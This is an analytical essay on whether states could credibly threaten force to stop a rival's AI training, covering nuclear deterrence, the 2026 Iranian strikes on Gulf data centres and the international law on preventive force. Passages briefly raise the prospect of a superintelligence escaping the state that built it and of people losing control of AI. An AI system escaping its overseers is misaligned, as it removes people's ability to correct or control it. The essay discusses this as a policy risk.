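Fearon doubts that even enormous wealth from AI would let a country conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poor country can keep bidding if it cares enough about the outcome. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet the United States has not been able to coerce it into giving up its nuclear weapons. Fearon concludes that the danger of a rival getting AGI first does not justify a pre-emptive attack.

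Fearon suggests that a government could use decoys, move its weapons at random, and keep missile submarines in inland waters such as Lake Baikal, where enemy submarine hunters cannot follow. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop.

On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, consider each part of a nuclear force and reach a broadly similar conclusion. A single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one would have failed. AI could search satellite images for missile trucks much faster than people can, but the defender could hide the trucks under netting. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. Even if an attack destroyed the British government, British submarine commanders would still have sealed letters from the prime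 minister, which might order them to retaliate.

A small failure rate would matter a great deal. If B destroyed 99 percent of an arsenal of 600 warheads, six would survive. If B's missile defence then had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, there would still be a 47 percent chance that at least one got through. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (Weisiger, 2025) argues that even the best option an AGI might identify would still be a gamble.

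Even an imperfect strike might hurt A's position, however. Winter-Levy notes that American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", whose supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing 20. If B thought it would lose only two, it might take risks in a crisis that it would otherwise avoid.

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) leave open whether AI will overcome nuclear deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons use old technology and are not connected to networks that an AI could hack. But if one state learned to disable the others' weapons, it would soon be the only nuclear power and could demand tribute or seize territory.

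Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, describes how a state that is behind in AI might come to threaten force. He argues that nuclear arsenals are safe mainly because neutralising them costs so much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could cut the leader's cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten or more. If interceptors then cost $100,000 while the lagging state's missiles still cost $1 million, missile defence would become affordable. The leader could put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, search the oceans with radar and laser satellites, and follow submarines with underwater drones. With more accurate missiles, it could also use smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands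 of people instead of tens of millions.

Pimpale's figures do not quite support a tenfold saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 percent of spending and administration for 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all of that for free, the companies would still pay for manufacturing and launches, which make up the other 31 to 51 percent, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach ten, they would also have to cut those remaining costs by about 70 to 80 percent. He thinks components could become much cheaper, since a device that measures a satellite's orientation can cost $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. That is plausible for some items but less so for fuel, metal and factory work.

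He also assumes that the laggard's costs stay the same. A state whose AI was a year behind would probably get most of the same savings a year later. The argument is therefore strongest when the laggard is many years behind, or when progress is so fast that even a short delay matters. Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the second possibility seriously and warn of "windows of vulnerability" in which AI improves faster than governments can adapt their forces. A's spies and satellites could see B filling the ocean with sensors, but might not notice if B's AI suddenly got much better at interpreting data B already had.

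### The laggard's dilemma

If Fearon is right, A has little reason to threaten B over a training run. B's AI may make B richer and stronger, but A can still protect its most important interests with nuclear weapons, so Δ in Powell's formula stays small. If Δ is 0.1, as in the first row of the table, even a war that destroys 10 percent of the benefits is not worth fighting. B can work this out too, so it would have good reason to think the threat is a bluff. Fearon observed in 1995 that a declining state would not decline at all if it could commit itself to fight later instead of giving in, and a secure arsenal largely provides that commitment.

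If Pimpale is right, A has a strong motive to threaten force, but the weapons behind its threat are losing their value. In the earlier example, the project was worth 100 to B and B would lose 400 in an attack, so B would hold back if it thought an attack more than 25 percent likely. Once B can stop half of A's weapons, its expected loss from an attack falls to 200, and it would hold back only if it thought an attack more than 50 percent likely. Once B can stop three-quarters of them, the expected loss is 100, and B has no reason to hold back even if an attack is certain. B can therefore gain by stalling. It could offer talks, or pause one project while continuing another, until A's threat no longer deterred it. Pimpale warns that attacks on the leader's AI projects would work only if they came early, before the leader had trained the AIs that mattered.

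In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI to escape nuclear deterrence. That might be long enough for A to notice and act. But A could spend those years protecting its arsenal instead of threatening B. It could build more launchers and decoys, or let more commanders order a launch. Goldstein and Salib also mention "dead hand" systems that fire automatically, and a hidden stockpile that a desperate state could threaten to explode on its own soil to cause a nuclear winter. Such measures would raise the risk of an accidental war, but most governments would probably try the milder ones before attacking a nuclear power. Pimpale thinks a build-up would help only for a while, since B could add weapons more cheaply than A.

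In theory, fear of losing control of AI offers a way out of the dilemma. Rendall and colleagues stress that a superintelligence might escape from the state that built it, and A's missiles might not deter an escaped AI. A could therefore want to stop B's project even if A's own arsenal were secure. However, A would have to apply the same argument to its own research and persuade B that it was sincere.

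### Russia, China, North Korea and Pakistan

Russia best fits the description of a nuclear-armed state that is behind in AI. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack a rival's AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Its thousands of warheads could also do enormous damage if it carried out a threat. But its arsenal would be among the hardest to destroy, which weakens its motive to attack. It could also build more weapons like Poseidon if missile defences improved.

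China is not far enough behind to need such a threat. According to Chatham House, the United States and China have most of the world's frontier AI research, investment and computing power. The best Chinese models are some months behind the leading American ones, though American companies have stronger models they have not released. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. It can also copy American methods or try to steal the models. However, it has fewer chips, and Delaney points out that it might fall behind even with the same models. China also has a much smaller nuclear arsenal than Russia. If American AI suddenly began improving itself and China could not keep up, China would have a strong motive to threaten force and little time to act.

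Delaney thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, which implies about a 42 percent chance of both. These attacks include cyberattacks and secret sabotage, and he considers missile strikes much less likely. His estimates are personal judgements and assume that the United States tries to build superintelligence alone.

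China might also respond by speeding up its own AI development. A Lowy Institute essay argues that in a winner-takes-all race, each side will launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI rather than let the other go first. A government that thought it could still win would have little reason to make a threat that might also stop its own project.

North Korea has only a few dozen warheads, so improvements in surveillance and missile defence would endanger it sooner than Russia or China. But it already faces much stronger enemies. Winter-Levy estimates that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times its economic strength, so a more advanced American AI would change its position less than China's, unless that AI could find all of North Korea's missiles. By threatening American data centres, Kim Jong Un would risk his government's survival to prevent a danger he could probably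 reduce by hiding his launchers better.

Pakistan mainly fears India, which could buy advanced AI from an American company instead of developing it. Pakistan could not stop that company from training the AI by threatening India, and its missiles cannot reach the United States. It would have more reason to object if India started using AI to track Pakistan's mobile launchers. Its red line would then apply to the use of AI rather than its development, and it could make the threat part of its existing plans for a war with India.

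### If the United States fell behind

An American government might be more tempted by force than this suggests, because it has more to lose even if its national survival is secure. Goldstein and Salib argue that if China won the AI race and nuclear deterrence held, the United States could still defend its own territory but could no longer police the world. It would struggle to convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A nuclear threat over a Chinese training run would be hard to believe for the same reason, unless Washington thought its submarines were in danger.

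Conventional force would be more tempting, since the United States has bombers and missiles that can reach China and has already bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Stokes's proposed exercise on when to intervene shows that some American experts already take the option seriously. But China, unlike Iran, could respond with nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over an apparently harmless activity in the other's territory, though they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

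*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the problem facing a government that is ahead. If superintelligence would give the United States decisive power over China, the United States has a reason to race to build it, but China has a reason to attack before it is ready.

### Middle powers

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* considers the choices of both superpowers and weaker states. It assumes that access to AI overwhelmingly determines who has power, and that the leader's advantage grows once AI has automated most AI research. In the model, a race without an international agreement ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the rest, a losing superpower attacks while it still can, or people lose control of AI. Middle powers can neither win the race nor stop it alone, so their safety depends on what the superpowers do.

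If Fearon is right, middle powers with nuclear weapons, such as Britain, France and Pakistan, could protect their most important interests without leading in AI, so their fate would not depend entirely on access to it. But they would still have trouble stopping a superpower's project. Britain and France are also American allies, and would probably rather ask for access to American AI than threaten an attack. Several middle powers acting together could put more pressure on the leader through trade and the supply of chipmaking equipment, without threatening force.

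### What the leader could offer

The leader might be able to remove the laggard's reason to fight. Pimpale doubts that the leader would sign a treaty for this purpose, because only the laggard would gain. Fearon's theory suggests that the leader could gain too, because a rising state that gives up some of its new strength may avoid a war. European powers once did something similar when a state that had gained territory agreed to compensate the others.

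B could limit the satellites and interceptors that endanger A's missiles, or give A access to its best models. Delaney considers a more unusual promise, in which the United States would train its AI never to help overthrow a foreign government and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. A would need a way to check that the AI had the rule. B would also have to give up part of its lead, and would probably do so only if it thought A might otherwise attack.

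## What did the 2026 attacks on Gulf data centres show?

During its war with the United States and Israel in 2026, Iran attacked several commercial data centres in the Gulf, then threatened to destroy an unfinished AI campus there if the United States bombed Iranian power plants. No state has openly bombed a data centre to stop a rival from developing AI, but Iran's attacks are the best evidence so far of what such strikes can do. Its threat is a rare case of a government trying to deter an attack by threatening a data centre.

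### The strikes on Amazon

Before sunrise on 1 March, the day after the war began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI. Both belong to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. A third AWS site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning.

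Accounts of the Bahrain attack differ. Kahn (2026) writes in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that drones or missiles struck all three sites. RUSI attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a nearby strike, and AWS said a drone had hit "in close proximity" to the building. AWS was in the best position to know, although The Stack reports that the company first blamed unnamed "objects" for the damage in the UAE and took nearly 36 hours to mention drones. Iran's Fars News Agency said the attack on the Bahrain site was deliberate. Fars and AWS may both be right, since a drone aimed at the building could have missed it.

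The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. The attacks disrupted about 60 AWS services, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Banks, payment companies and the taxi and delivery platform Careem had trouble, and some outages lasted more than a day.

Iran damaged AWS sites in Bahrain again in March and April, according to the Lebanese digital rights group SMEX. AWS divides each region into "availability zones", groups of buildings far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. In April AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September it announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three UAE zones (Markovic 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer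 data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones, and promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Iran may not have been the only country to attack data centres. SMEX cites reports from civil society groups that American and Israeli forces struck at least two in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. SMEX gives no dates for those strikes. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls 1 March the first documented time that a military operation deliberately targeted commercial data centres.

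### How much did the strikes destroy?

Iran did this damage with only propeller-driven drones, not the hypersonic missiles that Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind. Sam Winter-Levy pointed out that an attacker can take a data centre offline by destroying some of its cooling equipment, which usually stands outside. Six months after the attacks, AWS had still not restored normal service in either country, though the continuing war must have slowed the repairs.

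The permanent losses were smaller than the physical damage suggests. AWS lost only data that had no copy elsewhere, and most customers had already moved to other regions, using backups where they had them. An AI company that kept copies of its model elsewhere would still have the model, but it would need tens of thousands of free chips to resume a large training run. The head of an AWS partner company says in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity is. The attacks therefore support the view that bombing can substantially delay an AI project, but they give no reason to think it can end one.

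### Why Iran chose data centres

The Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Amazon sells computing to the Pentagon, and Kahn cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud service, to assess intelligence and identify targets during the war. But UNIDIR finds no public evidence that the attacked sites were helping the war effort, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether they were.

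RUSI suggests other motives that fit the evidence better. The strikes hurt the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, used up their air defences and disrupted ordinary life. They also threatened American technology companies, whose shares drive much of the American stock market's growth.

About ten days after the first strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of some 30 further targets linked to companies including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. According to Euronews, which SMEX quotes, most were listed because they helped develop AI or coordinated cloud services in the region. The list was the closest the episode came to an attack on AI development, but Tasnim justified it by saying the war had spread to infrastructure, and did not demand that anyone stop building AI.

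Shortly before the Stargate threat, the Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. The list included G42, an Emirati AI company, as well as American firms such as Apple and Nvidia, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026).

### The threat to Stargate

G42 leads the construction of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion cluster in Abu Dhabi whose partners include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Its planned capacity is one gigawatt, about the same as the New Carlisle site's. On 3 April Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari of the Revolutionary Guard released a video that zoomed in on a patch of desert, then revealed the campus there with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". According to TNW (2026), this was the Guard's first threat to destroy a particular installation.

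President Trump had threatened to bomb Iran's power plants. Zolfaghari said that if he did, Iran would annihilate Israel's power plants, energy infrastructure and information technology, along with similar companies in the region that had American shareholders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran threatens 'complete and utter annihilation' of OpenAI's $30B Stargate* (2026). Some of this was a threat to retaliate in kind, but the threat to Stargate was cross-domain, because Iran would be attacking a computing campus in response to strikes on power plants. Iran could not easily bomb power plants in the United States, so it threatened valuable American-linked property within its reach.

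The threat was well designed in two respects. A bombed power plant is hard to hide, so Iran would know whether the United States had attacked one. The United States could also comply by not bombing power plants, and would lose nothing else by doing so. A threat to deter an AI training run would have neither advantage.

Trump was the obvious audience, but Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed and the American companies involved had more to lose, and they could lobby Washington. Sheikh Tahnoun controls G42 and is the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother. The reference to American shareholders suggests that Iran also hoped to worry investors.

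Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) concludes that the threat was more than rhetoric because Iran had shown that it could hit large data centres. The video also showed that Iran knew where the site was. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops, and that its location had not been public, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

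Tom's Hardware wondered why Iran had not already attacked Stargate if it could, and whether the March strikes were lucky shots. Air defences around the base may partly explain Iran's restraint. But Iran also had a reason to leave the campus alone, because threatening it gave Iran leverage only while it was intact.

The threat was weaker in size than in credibility. In the notation used earlier, the United States was B, which holds back if *q* × *C* > *V*. The March strikes had raised *q*, Washington's estimate of the chance of an attack. But *C*, the cost to the United States, was modest. Stargate was unfinished, with only its first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and much of the loss would have fallen on the UAE. Even the full $30 billion is less than a seventh of the $220 billion that Amazon alone planned to invest that year. A president who thought bombing power plants would win the war would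 probably have accepted the risk.

### Did the threat protect Iran's power plants?

On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" unless Iran reopened the Strait of Hormuz. But less than two hours before his deadline, he agreed to a two-week ceasefire and called off the strikes on power plants and bridges.

There are several other explanations for the ceasefire. In *President Trump Provides a Statement on a Temporary Ceasefire with Iran* (2026), Trump credits a request from Pakistan's leaders, a ten-point Iranian proposal and the success of the American campaign, and makes the ceasefire conditional on Iran opening the strait. Legal experts had told NPR that destroying infrastructure so widely would be a war crime (Michigan Public, 2026). Business Recorder's *Two-week window for peace* (2026) calls the decision the latest example of Trump backing down from a severe threat.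 His silence about Stargate proves little, because leaders rarely admit that an enemy frightened them, but nobody has produced evidence that Stargate influenced him.

Suppose Trump would have called off the strikes 60 percent of the time without the Stargate threat and 70 percent of the time with it. Since he did call them off, the chance that the threat made the difference is 10 out of 70, or one in seven. These numbers are invented, but they show why a threat deserves little credit for an outcome that was already likely.

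The threat faced a harder test when the ceasefire collapsed in July. On 17 July Iran acknowledged "attacks on power infrastructure" for the first time during the American air campaign. Its energy ministry did not specify whether the attacks had hit power plants, transmission lines or something else, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026). If the attacks hit plants, the threat had failed to deter them. If they hit only lines, the United States may have been using salami tactics, damaging Iran's electricity supply without quite doing what Zolfaghari had forbidden.

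Either way, Iran did not respond by destroying Stargate. On the same day, Kuwait reported that an Iranian attack had started a fire at a power and water plant, according to Naharnet's *Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar report Iranian attacks including on infrastructure* (2026). Reuters mentioned no attack on the Stargate campus when it described the project in September, and G42 said at the time that work was going as planned.

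Iran's next threat was mostly about energy. At the end of July, Trump was considering what he called "the biggest attack since World War II". Two officials told AFP that Iran had warned its neighbours through intermediaries that if the US hit Iranian power plants, it would "black out" the Gulf country by country and attack the desalination plants that supply most of the region's drinking water (Naharnet, *Iran threatened to 'black out' Gulf if US hit power plants*, 2026). Trump called off the attack, citing requests from Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar as well as hope for a breakthrough in talks.

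There is better evidence that the August threat worked, because the countries Iran had threatened asked Trump to stop and he said he had listened. They might have asked anyway, since Iran had been bombing them for months. But Iran was now threatening to retaliate in kind, against water and electricity that millions of people needed every day, and losing those was much more frightening than losing an unfinished AI campus.

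### A hard case to apply to AI rivals

Iran was already at war when it attacked Amazon's data centres, and American and Israeli forces had killed its leader the day before. Bombing a few data centres added little to what it stood to lose, so the additional *K* in the earlier notation was small. A government deciding whether to bomb a rival's training run in peacetime would have to weigh all the losses from a war it might start. Iran's attack is therefore weak evidence that such a government would strike.

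Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so we cannot learn from this case whether a nuclear threat over computing would be believable. America's nuclear weapons did not protect American companies' data centres abroad, which fits the evidence from Ukraine that nuclear powers cannot easily deter conventional attacks on things that matter less than their survival.

The data centres attacked were in countries without nuclear weapons. An attack on one in Indiana or Inner Mongolia would be far riskier, since the United States and China have nuclear weapons. UNIDIR also warns that because cloud computing crosses borders, a country at war may attack data centres in neutral states to cut off its enemy's computing.

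Finally, Iran wanted to raise the cost of the war, which it could do by hitting almost any expensive American property. A state trying to prevent superintelligence would have to stop a particular project and keep it stopped. The Gulf attacks show that stopping a project can be easy, at least where data centres have no air defences of their own.

### Building for the next attack

SMEX reports that Pure DC, a British operator with a damaged site in the UAE, quickly paused all its investments in the region. But Amazon said it would stay in both countries, and *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026) reports that speakers at a forum in June said major companies "aren't going to walk away". RUSI notes that the Gulf still has the cheap energy and government money that attracted these companies.

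The companies may be staying, but the design of their data centres is likely to change. Stargate is the first phase of a campus that the UAE originally planned to cover 26 square kilometres and use five gigawatts. Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the government was revising them. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground and the most sensitive inside mountains. They also planned to add interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or timetable.

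If other countries copy these measures, threats against AI projects will become harder to carry out. Suppose that state A has an 80 percent chance of destroying any one site and would lose 500 if state B completed its project. If the project is in one place, an attack is worth 400 to A. If B spreads the project over five sites and can finish it at any one of them, A must destroy all five. A's chance of success then falls to about 33 percent, and the value of an attack falls to 164. However, training one model across distant sites is slower and more difficult for B, and a single remaining site might not have enough chips to finish the job.

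Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted rivals to limit such protection, but the UAE has an ordinary reason to build it, because Iran has bombed data centres there. A rival might not be able to tell from satellite images whether the owner of a new underground data centre feared drones or was hiding an attempt to build superintelligence.

The Gulf remains dangerous. In early December, the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes and their talks remained stalled, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026).

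## Can peaceful computing justify a threat of force?

Iran attacked the Gulf data centres during a war. A government that threatened to bomb a rival's data centre over a training run would be threatening to start a war over something that is legal where it happens. No treaty prohibits training an AI model of any size, and ordinary people use the finished model to write software or translate documents. A threat over AI would be hard to justify under either the law on when a state may use force or the separate law on what it may attack once fighting begins.

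### When may a state use force?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, with two main exceptions. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs", and Article 42 allows the Security Council to use force to keep the peace.

The Security Council can act against any "threat to the peace", even if nobody has attacked, so in principle it could authorise the bombing of a data centre. But each of its five permanent members can veto such a decision, even one directed against itself. The United States and China could therefore protect their own companies' projects, and a state that wanted to bomb those projects would have to claim self-defence.

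Lawyers disagree about whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. Those who say yes usually cite the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels in 1837. Militia from British Canada crossed the Niagara River and set the ship on fire. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that such a raid could be justified only by a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The force also had to be proportionate.

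Like most data centres, the *Caroline* was private property on another country's soil, but the rebels it supplied were already fighting. Even so, scholars still disagree about whether the raid passed Webster's test, as Craig Forcese explains in *The Merits of the Case*, a chapter of his book on the raid. The test requires a threat that leaves "no moment for deliberation", but a four-month training run leaves plenty of time for it.

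### What the Security Council decided about Osirak

After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, its ambassador told the UN Security Council that the right of self-defence had widened in the nuclear age. The Council rejected this argument in *Resolution 487* (1981), which strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter and called on Israel to refrain from "any such acts or threats thereof". All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favour, according to the Council's voting record.

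The Council also recognised the "inalienable sovereign right" of Iraq and all other states to develop technology for peaceful purposes. If that right covers a reactor that can make some plutonium, it should cover a commercial training run. But the Council gave weight to Iraq's acceptance of inspections. The head of the IAEA told the Council that inspectors had visited Iraq's older research reactor since 1973 without finding a violation. No comparable agency inspects AI projects, so state B could not cite a similar record in its defence.

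The resolution had little practical effect, and the Council imposed no sanctions. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said she had voted for the resolution because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means, which left open whether a later attack might have been lawful. The Council did not condemn Israel for bombing Syria's reactor in 2007, or Israel and the United States for bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A state that has a veto, or a friend with one, need not fear punishment by the Council, but it has more reason to worry about how other governments will react.

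### Is it legal just to make the threat?

*Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a non-binding advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, states that if using force would be illegal in a given case, threatening to use it is illegal too. No government that addressed the court disputed this, including those that defended nuclear deterrence. State A can therefore lawfully warn that it will retaliate if State B invades, but it can lawfully threaten to bomb a training run only if the bombing itself would be lawful.

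The International Court of Justice split seven to seven on nuclear weapons, and its president cast the deciding vote. The prevailing judges held that using them would generally violate the laws of war, but could not decide whether it would be lawful in an "extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. A government that feared a rival's superintelligence might try to rely on this phrase, but the judges left open how a state may defend itself and did not change the rules on when self-defence begins. The court also requires self-defence to be proportional to the armed attack, and before an attack there is nothing to measure the response against.

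The judges agreed unanimously that a nuclear threat must respect the laws of war, which forbid states to target civilians. State A could not lawfully threaten State B's cities to stop an AI project, even if it were right about the danger.

### Which data centres are lawful targets?

Once fighting begins, the laws of war bind the aggressor and the victim equally. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* applies these laws to the Gulf strikes. An attacker may hit an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring "a definite military advantage". Whether a data centre qualifies usually depends on how armed forces use it or plan to use it. A contract between its owner and an army does not by itself make it a target. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that is in doubt must treat the site as civilian.

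The table applies these rules to B's data centres.

| What the data centre is doing | May A start a war over it? | May A bomb it in a war already under way? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a commercial model | No | Not unless the armed forces use the site or will use it |
| Training a model for B's navy | No | Probably, if civilian losses are not excessive |
| Serving civilians, after training a military model last year | No | No |
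| Running an attack that is about to begin | Yes, if self-defence can start early | Yes, if civilian losses are not excessive |

A general-purpose model is hard to place in the table because A fears that B's government will later put a commercial product to military use. Planned military use can make a site a target, but Just Security notes that the expected contribution cannot be "merely hypothetical or speculative". A would have a better case if B's armed forces had already ordered the model. As they buy more commercial AI, more data centres will become lawful targets in wartime.

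Many data centres serve both soldiers and civilians. The usual view is that the entire building becomes a target if the armed forces use part of it, but governments and lawyers disagree about whether to count damage to the civilian servers inside when judging if an attack is excessive. The United States and Israel do not count it, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) thinks attackers must. Both sides count foreseeable harm outside the building if it leads to death, injury or physical damage. The loss of a critical medical service would count, but trouble with online banking normally would not. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) adds that the more civilians depend on a site, the more seriously an attacker must consider the harm and look for alternatives.

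Moffet and Travers (2026), in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, take a stricter view. They argue that attacks on data centres are generally prohibited, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers in a shared building, and the others may run water supplies or hospitals. They think Iran probably committed war crimes. Just Security finds too little public information for a firm verdict, which seems the safer conclusion. If the whole building is a lawful target, destroying it is not indiscriminate in itself, though the civilian losses may still be excessive.

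A remote campus built only for training would probably do less for hospitals and banks than Amazon's sites in the Gulf, so A could bomb it with less harm to civilians. But if the campus trained only commercial models, it would do nothing for B's armed forces, and A could not call it a military target. Its engineers would be civilians. UNIDIR notes that such staff can lose their protection if they take a direct part in hostilities, but training a commercial model in peacetime is not direct participation.

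The ICRC's approach would also require A to use a cyberattack instead of bombing the building if the cyberattack could stop the military work and spare the civilian servers. A would have to do this even though sabotage is the weaker deterrent.

### Could a training run be an imminent threat?

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) invokes Article 51 and argues that the scale and speed of the danger may require a state to act first. Some legal opinion supports part of this. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of the experts involved rejected the idea that a threat is imminent only if the attack is moments away. They thought a state could act in its "last feasible window of opportunity", when waiting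 any longer would leave it unable to defend itself.

Suppose B's AI is about to begin improving itself and within months could find all of A's submarines. If A waits until B prepares an attack, A may have no defence left. Webster's test is based on the assumption that a state that waits can still fight. If superintelligence made that assumption false, it would be odd to require A to give up its only chance to survive.

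But the same experts required the attacker to be clearly committed to launching an armed attack. B's leaders may want only profit or prestige, or may fear falling behind A. Governments have never accepted that a rival's growing power is itself an armed attack. If it were, almost any arms build-up would justify war.

A would also need good evidence, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's AI progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Suppose one in 50 large projects is a real attempt at superintelligence, and A's spies flag 90 percent of the real attempts but also 10 percent of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 18 real attempts and 98 ordinary projects. If A bombed every flagged project, about 84 percent of its strikes would hit ordinary projects.

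B could make the same argument with more justification than A. A has missiles that can reach B and has announced that it will fire them if B trains a certain model, which is much closer to a commitment to attack than anything B has done. If A may bomb a training run in its last window of opportunity, B could claim the right to bomb A's missile bases before B begins training.

Self-defence fits even less well if A's fear is that B will lose control of its AI, since nobody would be planning an attack. International law has a separate plea of necessity for a state that breaks a rule to escape a grave and imminent peril. Lawyers often cite Britain's bombing of the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. But the crew had left, and the ship was in international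 waters. Necessity does not excuse aggression against another state, so it would not cover bombing a working data centre on B's territory.

### Why the mismatch makes the threat less believable

B would find it harder to give in to a demand that it considered illegitimate. Its leaders would have to tell their public and their companies that a foreign government could decide what they were allowed to compute, and they might expect further demands. Let *H* be what B loses by being seen to submit. In the simple case of pure punishment, B now holds back only if

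*q* × *C* > *V* + *H*.

In the first example, B valued the project at 100 and would lose 400 in an attack, so it held back if it thought an attack was more than 25 percent likely. If B would also lose 60 by submitting to the threat, that threshold rises to 40 percent.

The mismatch also raises *K*, the cost to A of attacking. In the same example, an attack was worth 250 to A, so A should attack if the fighting would cost it 200. But if other states would see A as the aggressor, and A would lose another 80 in trade and alliances as a result, the total cost would be 280. A should then not attack, and B can work this out too.

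Allies can withhold practical help as well as approval. In 1986 the United States bombed Libya after an attack on a Berlin nightclub killed American soldiers. The United States claimed self-defence, but France and Spain refused to let the bombers cross their territory, so those flying from Britain had to take a longer route. Allies would have more reason to refuse help with a strike on a company's computers if nobody had died.

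Public support for preventive strikes depends on whether the target is a democracy. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Americans about bombing a country that would soon have its first nuclear weapon. Just over half were in favour if the country was not a democracy, compared with about 42 percent if it was. In Britain, support fell from about a third to a fifth. People were less willing to strike a democracy mainly because they found it less threatening and had stronger moral objections to attacking it, not because they expected the attack to cost more or to fail.

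A real attack was not popular either. In a CNN poll taken just after American aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, 56 percent of Americans disapproved of the strikes. These surveys were about nuclear weapons, which people already know are dangerous. A president who wanted to bomb a data centre would first have to persuade people that it was dangerous, though public support would be easier to win if the rival were an autocracy such as China.

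Finally, others could use any justification that A offers. In 2004 a panel advising the UN secretary-general rejected preventive attacks that lacked the Security Council's approval, warning that "allowing one to so act is to allow all". The United States would have particular reason to worry because, according to Moffet and Travers, it has 45 percent of the world's more than 12,000 data centres. The American view that damage to civilian servers does not count would also make it easier for an enemy to defend bombing a site that the Pentagon shared with other customers.

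A threat could still be credible. In 1962 Cuba had every right to accept Soviet missiles, but the American threat to remove them by force was credible. Washington avoided claiming self-defence, partly because Moscow could have used the same argument about American missiles in Turkey. Instead, it sought and won the Organization of American States' endorsement of the blockade. A government that feared for its survival would probably break the law if it had to. But it would struggle to win a similar endorsement over AI, since Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.

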